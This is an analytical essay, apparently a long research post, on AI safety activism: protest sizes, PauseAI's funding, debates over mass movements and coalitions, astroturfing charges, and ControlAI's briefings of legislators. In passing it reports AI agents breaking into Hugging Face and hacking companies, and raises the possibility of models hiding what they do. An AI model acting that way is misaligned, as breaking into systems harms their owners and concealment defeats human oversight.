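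Counts of the San Francisco march on 11 July differ by a factor of two. Hindustan Times, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reported over 200 marchers. The German left-wing site rf-news, in *San Francisco*, reported about 350 and noted that police closed streets for them, although earlier protests at OpenAI had ended in arrests. Financial Express reported about 400, and Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, reported "hundreds". Africanews reported dozens at the September march, while Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen.

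The attendance figures for London in November are further apart. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported hundreds of people at a PauseAI UK march. A correspondent for TASS, the Russian state news agency, saw about 1,000 at Downing Street, according to Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*. The two reports probably describe the same protest.

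| Date | Place | Number | Who gave the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen | Transformer |
| February 2026 | London | About 300 at the peak | Transformer |
| | | 500 over the day | Pull the Plug, an organiser |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Trazzi, the organiser, in Financial Express |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Over 200 | San Francisco Chronicle, in Hindustan Times |
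| | | About 350 | rf-news |
| | | About 400 | Financial Express |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
| November 2026 | London | Hundreds | Yeni Şafak |
| | | About 1,000 | TASS correspondent, in Подмосковье сегодня |

These crowds are tiny compared with those for other causes. London police estimated that about 300,000 people joined a march for a ceasefire in Gaza in November 2023, roughly a thousand times the peak of the February AI march. The September protesters in San Francisco walked past Dreamforce, a technology conference with about 43,000 visitors. But large crowds don't guarantee success. Police estimated that around 750,000 people joined the London march against the Iraq war in February 2003, and Britain still joined the invasion the next month.

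Critics of small protests say a movement that stays small shows its weakness. One critic made a similar argument to Elmore online, drawing on campaigns he had joined over internet freedom and a controversial railway station in his home town in Germany. He said those protests were large almost from the start and followed heavy coverage in the press and on social media. He guessed that a protest movement that goes many months without growing probably never will, and that its early protests may even make the public slightly harder to rouse later.

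Elmore answered that movements very rarely begin with huge protests. Even crowds that look spontaneous usually follow years of organising. Her example was the Women's March of 2017, which relied on a coalition with a long history of smaller events. Another participant pointed out that the opponents of the German station could draw on decades of environmental protest. Elmore may be right that large protests need earlier organising, and the critic may also be right that AI protests won't necessarily provide it.

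The London numbers give Elmore some support. PauseAI UK's crowds grew from two people in 2023 to a few dozen, then 300, then somewhere between "hundreds" and 1,000. But the jump in February came when Pull the Plug joined in and brought people whose worries went well beyond extinction, so PauseAI's patient organising doesn't explain all of the growth. Growth also seems to have slowed, from perhaps tenfold in the eight months before February to at most about threefold in the nine months after it, even though the news about AI had become much more frightening.

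The evidence from San Francisco seems more favorable to the critic. Elmore told him that PauseAI's protests there had stayed at about 25 to 40 people, although the group was active in more places. Trazzi then drew nearly 200 in March with a new campaign and a new demand. Depending on whose count is right, the July crowd was either about the same size or twice as large. Turnout fell to two dozen in September, but that march was on a Thursday morning and July's was on a Saturday, so the drop is weaker evidence against protest. Still, the September march came in the same fortnight as the rush of sign-ups in Britain, which shows that alarming news alone isn't enough to draw a large crowd. Activists were outside OpenAI again in October for a nationwide protest that KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covered.

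The counts fit a modest version of Elmore's claim. Small groups can survive long enough to recruit people when events alarm them, but they haven't yet got many of those people to march. If at least 20,000 people signed up to PauseAI UK in September and 1,000 marched in November, at most one in twenty of the new supporters marched. Signing a form takes less effort than travelling to London for a Saturday march. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to another London march on 5 December, with separate blocs for climate campaigners, trade unionists and students.

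Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want to skip the small protests. On the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, readers can pledge to march on Washington if 100,000 people make the same pledge. As with Trazzi's demand on companies, nobody has to act until enough others have agreed to. This avoids a small march that would waste supporters' time and give opponents a photograph of the poor turnout. But signing a pledge takes little effort, and people who sign one don't learn to run a march or meet the friends who might persuade them to turn up. The threshold is also a hundred times the highest count for any of the AI marches in London or San Francisco.

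### The cost of keeping a movement alive

Protest is cheap, but its organisers can easily run out of money. PauseAI announced in mid-2026 that its funds would last until October. It needed $300,000 a year to keep its executive team and hold two conferences. One super PAC spent about three times that on advertisements in a single Montana primary. With about $1 million a year, PauseAI would hire regional organisers and staff for policy and fundraising, and start groups in Asia, where it had none. With $3.5 million, it would also run its first advertising campaigns.

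The British group was still marching in November, after the date when the international body had expected to run out of money. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the funding gap had closed, because national groups run much of their own work and volunteers can hold a march without a paid central team for a while.

Volunteers are also scarce. PauseAI says that early local groups sometimes collapsed because one or two people got busy or moved away. Its German branch now has a full-time volunteer who travels to new groups, helps with their first event and makes sure that each group can continue if its leader leaves. The French branch has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff. Fournes worked unpaid for two years, mostly on building that branch, and few people can afford to work unpaid for that long.

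About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer with PauseAI even before the autumn, and it said newcomers were arriving faster than it could take them in. The British sign-ups in September alone equalled at least eight years of applications at that rate. The sign-ups came a few weeks before the central team, which trains organisers and runs the shared tools, expected to run out of money to pay its staff.

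## The case against building a mass movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht warned the field against recruiting any popular following, and he expected such a movement to do more harm than good. He wrote this two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book and a year before the rush of sign-ups to PauseAI.

### Leicht's premises

He thinks useful AI policy changes too quickly for a movement to follow. Campaigners who organised in 2023 around a halt at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model that year, would by 2025 have been defending a demand that nobody could carry out. The right rule depends on how good Chinese models are and on how developers divide their computing power, and both keep changing. A small group of experts can drop an outdated demand quickly, but the members of a movement may treat the change as a betrayal. The proposals that safety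 groups had ready in 2025, such as transparency and whistleblower protection, were too dull to attract large protests.

Progress on AI safety is also hard to see, because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Road-safety campaigners could count deaths, so they could show their members why they were moving from seat belts to car design to speed limits. Some apparent victories on AI may even be harmful. If a company stops releasing its strongest models and uses them only internally, campaigners may celebrate while the danger grows out of public view.

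Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement, especially as populist campaigning for the 2028 election gets under way. He thinks few people will join because of an argument about losing control of AI, so organisers will have to recruit those who worry about jobs, the environment, inequality or the power of tech companies. These issues are easier to campaign on. Legislators could then satisfy the movement with laws that do nothing about AI's worst dangers.

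Leicht's argument about astroturfing starts from the Senate's vote against the moratorium on state AI laws. He believes senators took the opposition as a sign of real public feeling. A senator who hears from 5,000 angry people cares less about their votes than about how many other voters feel the same way. If she learns that donors paid to organise the 5,000, their anger is much weaker evidence of what other voters think. PauseAI also campaigned against the moratorium, but Leicht thinks its role was too small compared with that of the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon for the moratorium's supporters to exploit.

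Finally, Leicht thinks opponents will blame expert groups for whatever the movement does. Few outsiders can tell one AI safety organisation from another, and many of them share donors. The field had already suffered for its links to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder convicted of fraud. He reads the research on radical flanks as showing that moderates gain from extremists only when people can clearly tell the two apart.

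John Sherman, who makes videos about AI risk for a general audience, angrily told Leicht that a small group in San Francisco had no right to decide who talks about the greatest risk to his family. Leicht answered that he objected only to strategists building a movement for people, not to people taking part. If the public cares as much as Sherman believes, he added, nobody needs to build one. That reply assumes organisers can tell a movement that grows by itself from one that somebody built, which is doubtful given Elmore's point about the long organising behind the Women's March.

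### Narrow groups as an alternative

Leicht would prefer narrow organisations, each speaking for people with a stake in one problem. His example is Encode, a youth group that campaigned for laws against child sexual abuse material. He suggests similar groups for workers and for artists with copyright complaints. Members of such groups join for one issue, so the groups are less likely to drift from it. If one of them embarrasses itself, reporters are also less likely to blame AI safety researchers.

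American parents have since shown how well a narrow campaign can do. Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026) covered rallies in seven cities in November by an alliance of parents' organisations that want Google's AI out of classrooms. New York City had already imposed a one-year moratorium on generative AI for many younger pupils. On Election Day, just over a week before the rallies, Google announced that it would switch off its AI tools in schools unless administrators chose to turn them on. Google faced other pressure too, including from a family that sued it the next day over a chatbot on a school laptop, but Trazzi's marchers have won nothing comparable.

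The parents did not ask for safer frontier models, though, and a school that switches off a chatbot does not make those models safer. Leicht hopes narrow groups will supply "political muscle" from one policy fight to the next. He does not explain why parents who have won restrictions in classrooms would then lobby for tests of dangerous capabilities. Encode did broaden its work by also campaigning against the federal moratorium, but that made it less narrow than the groups he recommends.

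### The argument for allies

Alex McCoy, who led the left coalition at Humans First in the spring of 2026, thinks Congress will legislate on AI whether or not safety advocates take part. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he argued that the organised constituencies that do take part will decide what the law contains, and that the industry's money will always outweigh the safety argument unless safety advocates find allies. He said protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres can draw hundreds of people, unlike conversations about extinction among rich men in San Francisco. McCoy traces all these worries to the concentration of power in a few unaccountable investors and executives. Humans First's turn to the right in April 2026 left no obvious place for his coalition.

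Sherman's main concern is extinction, but he wants advocates to seek out anyone who worries about their children or a nearby data centre. Akshyae Singh, who trains online creators to talk about AI safety, complains that people in the field rarely try anything without proof that it will work, but nobody can prove that a coalition will work before it exists.

Some people with a popular grievance about AI do go on to join the safety movement. *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (Mickle, 2026) describes Jack Gardner, a bass player in Boise who was angry that AI had made songs from copyrighted music. He and his wife started a local PauseAI group, which now has 10 volunteers and 500 signatures on a petition to slow AI. Others stay focused on their original grievance. Bart and Amy Snyder, Republican farmers in Indiana, sued to halt a data centre 300 yards from their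 home and paid for a campaign to unseat three officials who had backed it. Mr Snyder says he will join forces with anyone, of any party, who opposes data centres, but his offer covers only that issue.

A wider backlash may also make people more willing to listen to the warning about extinction. Fortune (2026) compared Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with that of Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in May 2023 to warn about the technology. Hinton had no public anger to build on, whereas Coxon's warning spread at once and senators from both parties took it up. The comparison leaves out the news about AI agents hacking companies, which also made Coxon's claim easier to believe.

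The disagreement between McCoy and Leicht depends partly on how much a broad coalition would raise the chance of passing an AI law, and on how likely safety provisions would be to survive the bargaining. Suppose a law requiring tests of frontier models has a 10% chance of passing on its own, and a coalition could raise the chance of some AI law to 40%. The coalition helps only if the testing requirement has more than a 25% chance of surviving the bargaining (0.10 ÷ 0.40). McCoy would probably put that chance well above 25%, and Leicht well below. Transformer cites a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic in which extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. This supports McCoy's view that safety advocates need allies, but it also suggests that those allies would give up the testing requirement first.

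One reader of the Transformer article objected that a coalition built from left-wing causes would polarise the issue and could not move a right-wing administration. Another thought joblessness was a matter for governance, not safety, and that "centering the most impacted" made little sense for a danger that would kill everyone.

### What happened to extinction risk in the October walkout

The National Walkout to Freeze AI, held on 20 October 2026, tested the prediction of capture. Irreplaceable, a non-profit launched that August, organised it. KQED reports that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour union leaders founded the non-profit. Four days before the event, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed 22 partners, including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group. Only three (Stop the AI Race, Humans in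 Control and Evitable) work mainly on AI, and none is recognisably conservative.

According to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*, the organisers wanted a freeze on new AI development until the public had more say in how companies use the technology, a share of its economic benefits and stronger protection. Extinction risk was prominent in their programme. Irreplaceable sums up its aims as "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", and defines a slowdown as preventing AI systems that pose existential risks. The walkout's sign-up page quoted Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. The organisers' own complaints about lost jobs, surveillance and climate damage appeared further down the page.

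Local demonstrators had other priorities. At the Colorado School of Mines, the student who organised the walkout talked about cheating, the climate and computer engineers' job prospects, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. The organiser in downtown Denver wanted a statewide moratorium and guardrails on data centres. WTXL found students at Florida A&M worried mainly about surveillance and automated hiring. In Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026), the president of a teachers' union asked for "educators, not ed-tech". None of the protesters quoted in these three reports mentioned extinction. The reporters may have cut such remarks, but it would be odd for all three to leave out something so dramatic.

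This is the mismatch Leicht described. A Colorado legislator could answer the Denver rally with strict rules on where companies may build data centres. The companies would then build in another state and keep training new models.

Activists rallied in about 50 cities and campuses, though the organisers had aimed for 100 colleges. There is no reliable national head count. KQED counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office, the same number Torrez counted at the Stop the AI Race march in September. If that was typical, about 1,200 people took part nationwide, though a large campus may well have drawn more. The rallies had far more partners than any safety group could have assembled alone, but the crowd at OpenAI was no bigger than the one at the September march.

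Irreplaceable raised the risk of extinction again in November, when its education fund joined three other groups in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. According to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*, the plaintiffs want a California court to stop these companies from developing and releasing new models. They call the companies' work a public nuisance and cite employees' warnings that it could kill everyone on Earth. The chief executive of Heat Initiative, a child-safety group among the plaintiffs, spoke of chatbots that had pushed children towards suicide, then of systems that companies admit they may not be able to control.

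Influence between movements can therefore run the other way. In October the climate writer Bill McKibben wrote in *A human environmentalism* about pollution from data centres and lost jobs, and added that serious people think AI could kill most or all of us. He and the plaintiffs adopted the safety field's central argument without giving up their own causes.

Humans First fits Leicht's prediction better. Its founders set out to build a grassroots movement on AI safety and recruited Amy Kremer to reach conservatives. She became chair within months, and by the summer the group was staging a national day of protest against data centres. It kept its original aim, though, as the letter to Trump that Kremer signed shows.

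Neither group's record so far supports the prediction that popular causes will displace extinction risk. But Leicht expected this to take years, and Irreplaceable was less than two months old at the time of the walkout. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* says the group will agree on a legislative programme with its partners in 2027 and push a new president and Congress to pass it in 2029. The partners haven't yet had to choose between a clause on catastrophic risk and one on jobs or electricity bills.

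### Who believes the astroturfing charge

Soon after Leicht's essay appeared, officials were attacking AI safety's donors. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, complained of a "doomer industrial complex", and Fortune (2025) asked effective altruists to respond. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. One of its defenders said that wealthy people's agreement about a serious risk "isn't an argument against it". He was right about the risk, but Leicht was worried about what a senator can infer from a crowd, and who paid for the crowd affects that inference.

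Humans First faced the same attack in March 2026. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the pro-industry writer Jordan Schachtel called the group a "censorship vehicle" that effective altruists had disguised as a conservative uprising. Sacks repeated the charge on X. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*) that Humans First had taken no money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the donor critics name most often, and that he had given the Center for AI Safety nothing for several years. This answers only part of the complaint, because the centre helped found and finance the group.

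Irreplaceable is open to similar criticism. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reported that the group was paying organisers $2,000 a week and had named no donors. According to Protos, Jeremy Ornstein, who led the October rally outside OpenAI, also worked for the Center for AI Safety, and the founder of an AI safety fellowship had said Irreplaceable originated there. That account seems to conflict with KQED's list of founders, though unions and climate activists could have built on an idea from the centre.

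Leicht also expected critics to use the charge against people nobody had organised, and they have. Mickle reports that the industry blames the backlash on "doomers" and on residents who object to any building near them. Sandy Bahr runs a chapter of the Sierra Club, an old environmental group. She said she had been called many things but "doomers is a new one".

So far, the charge has persuaded fewer people than Leicht expected. Even Schachtel, in The Dossier's *The New Republic Says I’m an AI Zealot*, accepts that plenty of conservative scepticism about AI is "entirely genuine". The television reporters in Colorado, Florida and Boston covered the walkout as a story about worried students and did not mention who was paying the organisers. Politicians from both parties treat anger about data centres as real. According to The New Republic's *The Data Center Backlash Is a Rare Bright Spot in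 American Politics*, 71% of Americans told Gallup in May that they opposed new data centres in their communities, and in June Utah's senate president lost a Republican primary over one. Senators can judge public opinion from polls rather than from 5,000 protesters, so the protesters' funding matters less than Leicht supposed.

Extinction risk doesn't have the same protection. It ranks low in polls, and safety groups pay for much of the publicity it gets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million. An opponent could fairly ask how much of the resulting concern would exist without the payments. In Britain, the organisers of Pull the Plug say their backer is an anonymous person in the AI industry, according to a press report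 reposted by Formosa Deportiva (*Pull the plug*), and opponents could easily use this to discredit the group.

Advocates make similar accusations against the industry. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes Acutus, a news site that attacked safety advocates. Reporters at Model Republic found that only three of its 94 articles appeared to be written by people, and they thought its ownership traced back to OpenAI. PauseAI is not a neutral source, and the link to OpenAI remains unproven.

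### Changing demands, visible progress and blame

Protesters have changed their demands more easily than Leicht expected. Trazzi had already moved from a freeze to a conditional pause, and in October 2026 his group joined a walkout for an unconditional freeze. There is no sign that his supporters felt betrayed. A narrow demand even attracted some of them. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, says he would have stayed away from a march about "AI BAD" but admired the precision of the conditional pledge. The July crowd had come for many reasons, including rents, layoffs, extinction and the environment, according to Financial Express, but agreement on one demand was enough to get them to march together.

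A freeze also goes out of date less easily than a numerical threshold, because it applies wherever the frontier is. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, looks for lessons in the nuclear freeze campaign, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The campaign drew about a million people to Central Park in June 1982 with an easily understood demand. The two governments never agreed to the freeze, but in 1987 they signed a treaty to scrap a class of missiles. Leicht's premise is therefore weak as a claim about what can unite a movement, but stronger as a claim about drafting laws, because someone still has to decide which training runs a freeze would cover.

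His point about invisible progress still stands. Accidents such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, have given campaigners evidence of danger. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the break-in, according to Formosa Deportiva, and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. But accidents show only that a danger exists. A year without an accident could mean that companies had made their models safer or that the models had become better at hiding what they do, and campaigners could not tell which.

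Expert groups have had some of the trouble Leicht predicted. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man for throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI immediately condemned the attack. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the words.

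It is harder to show that any of this has reduced the experts' access. Trump signed his order on AI security less than two months after the attack on Altman's house, and press accounts attribute its weakening to tech lobbying, not to protesters' actions.

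## Whether to tell lawmakers the full argument

Suppose a Senate aide has given an advocate 20 minutes to discuss a bill on incident reporting, and she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that AI kills everyone. If she tells him this, he may decide she is a crank and never meet her again. If she talks only about the bill, she may get the reporting rule, but he won't know why she thinks it matters or how little of the danger it covers. When a lobbyist later offers him something in exchange for dropping the rule, he will have no strong reason to refuse.

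CeSIA would advise her to help with the bill first and raise the larger fear once the aide trusts her, while ControlAI would advise her to tell him about it that day.

### How the Direct Institutional Plan works

ControlAI's plan has two steps. The first is to write policies aimed at superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. The group has published a general plan, briefs for particular countries and a draft British bill. One proposal would require a company to show, before running a model, that it won't use forbidden capabilities such as hacking. The second is to inform everyone involved in the democratic process, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and to ask each of them to take a public position.

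Miotti, Amadori and Alfour compare the second step to a sales funnel in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*. A ControlAI staff member emails a legislator she has never met and asks for a meeting. There she explains what superintelligence is, how AI might improve itself and why many experts think it could kill everyone. She can point to the statement on extinction risk that the heads of the leading AI companies signed in 2023. She then asks the legislator to sign a campaign statement. If he signs, ControlAI makes harder requests, such as a speech or an amendment.

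Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, explained in February 2026 why he thinks it works. He says advocates have to get a politician's attention, then inform, persuade and give the politician something to do. Alfour thinks most policy groups worry far too much about persuasion, and so worry about respectability and the Overton window. In his experience, persuasion is the easiest step, because politicians don't want to die either and most of them have never heard the argument. Policy experts had warned ControlAI that extinction was too extreme a subject to raise with politicians, but Alfour says the results proved them wrong. If he is right, advocates who avoid mentioning extinction are doing so needlessly.

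His claim about ignorance is fairly well supported. Miotti and colleagues report that in most of their more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, no one had explained extinction risk to the lawmaker before. Legislators who agree to meet ControlAI are probably more curious about AI than those who don't, so the rest may know even less. After Jacob Coxon's public warning in September, an adviser on technology policy said most politicians in Washington were hearing from a researcher for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Some members of Congress had discussed existential concerns earlier. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes an April roundtable where these came up, although members also worried about AI pornography and about chatbots handling government data.

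There is also some evidence that milder complaints are a poor way to introduce people to extinction risk. One PauseAI organiser at first expected people who joined over other grievances to become concerned about extinction, but rejected that strategy after about a year of reflection and now thinks extinction should come first in everything PauseAI does. The Boise musician who started a PauseAI group did make that shift, but when the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody responded.

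### From briefing to signature

The fullest count of results is in lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Its two authors disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings in the UK and collected 125 signatures, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. About three staff did this in 16 months, starting with no parliamentary contacts.

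Dividing 125 signatures by 160 meetings gives a success rate of 78%, but that is too high because some politicians signed after an email or before their meeting began. Among those who had not already supported the campaign before their meeting, about 48.5% signed. If nearly all the meetings were first briefings with such politicians, they produced about 78 signatures, and the other 47 came some other way. The rate in the pilot was only a little over a third, so the group may have got better at briefing.

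Both rates count only legislators who took a meeting, so they leave out everyone who ignored the invitation. If ControlAI had to write to 600 people to get its 160 meetings, only 13% of the people it contacted would have signed after a briefing (78 ÷ 600).

Meetings were still far more effective than emails. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures, or at most one for every 1,000 emails.

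lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and puts its speed at or near the top. That depends on counting peers and devolved members. The Westminster signatures divide almost equally between the two Houses, so about 46 came from MPs, which is 7% of the Commons and a pace of about 35 a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won over 192 MPs in five and a half years, which is also about 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, got 87 MPs in one year. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask got 412 in three and a half years, and it ended in the Climate Change Act. These groups were campaigning on subjects that MPs already knew, and the Big Ask had several times as many staff. ControlAI's pace is respectable for a subject that most politicians had never considered, but other campaigns have recruited MPs much faster.

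Alfour expected the number of signatures to grow faster and faster. ControlAI had 112 in February and 125 in early May, and in August its *Superintelligent AI* still gave the total as "over 125". The staff had moved on to harder requests by then, which may explain why the count slowed.

The work abroad is newer, and its results are harder to compare.

| Country | Staff briefing lawmakers | Briefed | Signed |
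|---|---|---|---|
| UK | About 3 | 160+ meetings by May 2026 | 125 |
| Canada | 1 | About 100 lawmakers in nine months | 30+ by August 2026 |
| US | About 1.2 | 18 members of Congress, and staff at 90+ offices | – |
| Germany | – | – | 1 named in April 2026 |

The Canadian employee had never worked in policy. Canadian parliamentary committees later held several hearings on AI risk, at which ControlAI's staff and other experts testified about extinction. If nobody signed without a meeting, about three in ten of the Canadian lawmakers he briefed have signed, a lower rate than in Britain. The German effort had barely begun. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany named one supporter and still included a call for Canada to negotiate a treaty.

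### What a signature is worth

British signatories endorsed a statement of three short paragraphs. They first note that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. They then agree that specialised AI boosts growth, innovation and public services, but say that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. Finally, they urge the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. The statement does not mention a ban, and signatories don't have to say that they personally expect AI to kill anyone. A Labour MP who signs is asking his own government to do what it had already promised. lgonza rates this as a demanding request to make of a politician, which seems to overstate its difficulty.

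One critic of Alfour's claims looked up five of the MPs who had signed. He found that one had given a speech on superintelligence, and the others had said nothing about AI or had talked about deepfakes and data centres. He counted 35 signatories in the Commons and didn't think that was many, since 33 MPs had signed a motion about chatbots that same month. ControlAI's figures partly support him. Miotti and colleagues count 21 public declarations in which British lawmakers briefed by the group mentioned extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. Even if each came from a different lawmaker, that is about one in seven of those briefed.

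Another reader distinguished fake political actions from real ones, arguing that a politician will sign a vague statement once somebody gets his attention, but won't vote to cost an industry a great deal of money unless he comes to share the advocate's view of the world. Alfour replied that he wants the signature to be the first in a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last.

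ControlAI has since moved some way up that sequence. In January 2026, the House of Lords debated the risks of AI systems and, separately, superintelligence. This was a small step, since peers debate several subjects every sitting day. In March, 11 MPs co-sponsored an amendment that would have let a minister order the shutdown of an AI system or data centre in an emergency. In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. It would prohibit superintelligence and punish offenders with fines or prison. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

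That letter is much better evidence for Alfour's view than the 125 signatures, because its signatories backed a ban. If they all also signed the original statement, up to three-quarters of ControlAI's Westminster supporters were willing to back a ban when asked.

None of this is policy yet. The government said the bill was not the right approach. It also rejected the emergency "kill switch", as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that a backbencher's bill very rarely becomes law, because it gets little parliamentary time and usually lacks the government's support.

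On 30 November, though, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself beyond human control. He promised to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, which the September letter had also urged, but his four proposed guardrails don't include a ban. A prime minister has now publicly made a large part of ControlAI's argument, so it can't be far outside the Overton window in Britain. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he drew his warning from conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, so it's unclear how much the letter contributed to this shift, if at all.

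In *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, Miotti and colleagues think a fairly small budget could achieve a lot, because almost nobody wants to die and so few people have a reason to fight a ban. They estimate a 10% chance of getting an international ban with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million, though they admit in a footnote that these figures come mostly from gut feeling. One critic framed his objection in terms of mistake theory and conflict theory. In mistake theory, bad policy comes from ignorance, which a good briefing can cure, whereas in conflict theory it comes from opposed interests, which remain even when opponents are well informed.

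The record of ministers' meetings suggests that interests matter a lot. By lgonza's count, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI's supporters are mostly backbenchers and peers, while the companies have been talking to ministers, who can reject a proposal.

### How Congress responded to a plain warning

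Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone tested how US lawmakers respond to candour. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that more lawmakers who rarely join debates on AI responded than after earlier warnings by company staff. Senator Ted Cruz, who two years earlier had attacked RAND over Biden's order, called it "scary stuff" on television.

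Politicians evidently could hear the full argument without laughing. But Coxon had helped build the systems he was warning about, and politicians might have paid less attention to a lobbyist who used the same words. They may also have been more receptive because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer.

Cruz then promoted legislation that was narrower than the warning. He and Senator Amy Klobuchar want developers to work with government experts to test for catastrophic risks, particularly nuclear and biological ones. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said he had been working on the legislation since well before Coxon resigned. Miotti and colleagues argue that politicians who only vaguely fear AI will settle for half-measures. These senators had just heard a specific warning about extinction, and they still backed a bill that was already under way.

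Senator Bernie Sanders went much further. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill he introduced with Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that some current employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Miotti and colleagues had complained in the spring that such employees seldom say in public what they say at parties. The bill is still unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

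It also gave opponents something to attack. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) presented the ban as a British socialist import and quoted a writer who claimed that ControlAI had drafted the Sanders bill in London. The article also quotes TIME's report that ControlAI wrote the British bill and was consulted on the American one. The writer also drew attention to Jaan Tallinn, a ControlAI donor who led an early investment in Anthropic. Candour about extinction did not protect the group from questions about its money or from a false claim about who wrote the bill.

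### Soares and the moderates

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of MIRI argued that an advocate's manner matters as well as her message, because listeners take their cue from it. If she seems embarrassed to mention extinction, an official will find it embarrassing too, but he is more likely to take it seriously if she treats it as an obvious danger that Nobel laureates and company heads also fear. Soares described a dinner with an elected official at which the other guests would say only that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official was far more frightened than that, and talked about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps within three years.

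Soares's story shows that advocates can badly underestimate their audience, but one case can't show how often they do. An official who thought the subject absurd probably wouldn't have come to dinner with him. ControlAI's rate of 48.5% has the same problem, since nobody knows how the legislators who declined a meeting would have reacted. Officials who were put off also seldom say so.

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which develops AI control methods. In *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate* (2025), he defended "moderates", who try to get AI companies to adopt fairly cheap safety measures. He contrasted them with "radicals", who want costly restrictions on the whole industry. He argued that moderates are more likely to have their mistakes corrected because they spend their days trying to persuade company staff who know a great deal about AI. If a moderate gets a fact about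 training wrong, an engineer will notice. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who would miss the same error, so a radical can keep repeating it for years. Shlegeris accepted that moderates may become too friendly with the companies.

An engineer who had left machine learning to volunteer for PauseAI thought this was unfair to activists like him. His group had recently run a campaign accusing Google DeepMind of breaking specific testing commitments, and it had considered how the company's staff would feel. But he admitted that he had trouble getting company staff to engage in two-way conversation, which is the benefit Shlegeris was describing.

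The moderates' audience is selected too. People who think nobody should build advanced AI mostly don't take jobs at AI companies, or they leave as Coxon did. An engineer will readily tell Shlegeris that he has misunderstood how her company tests a model, but she is less likely to tell him that the company shouldn't exist. So working with insiders should keep a moderate's facts accurate but do much less to test his judgement about whether to stop building advanced AI.

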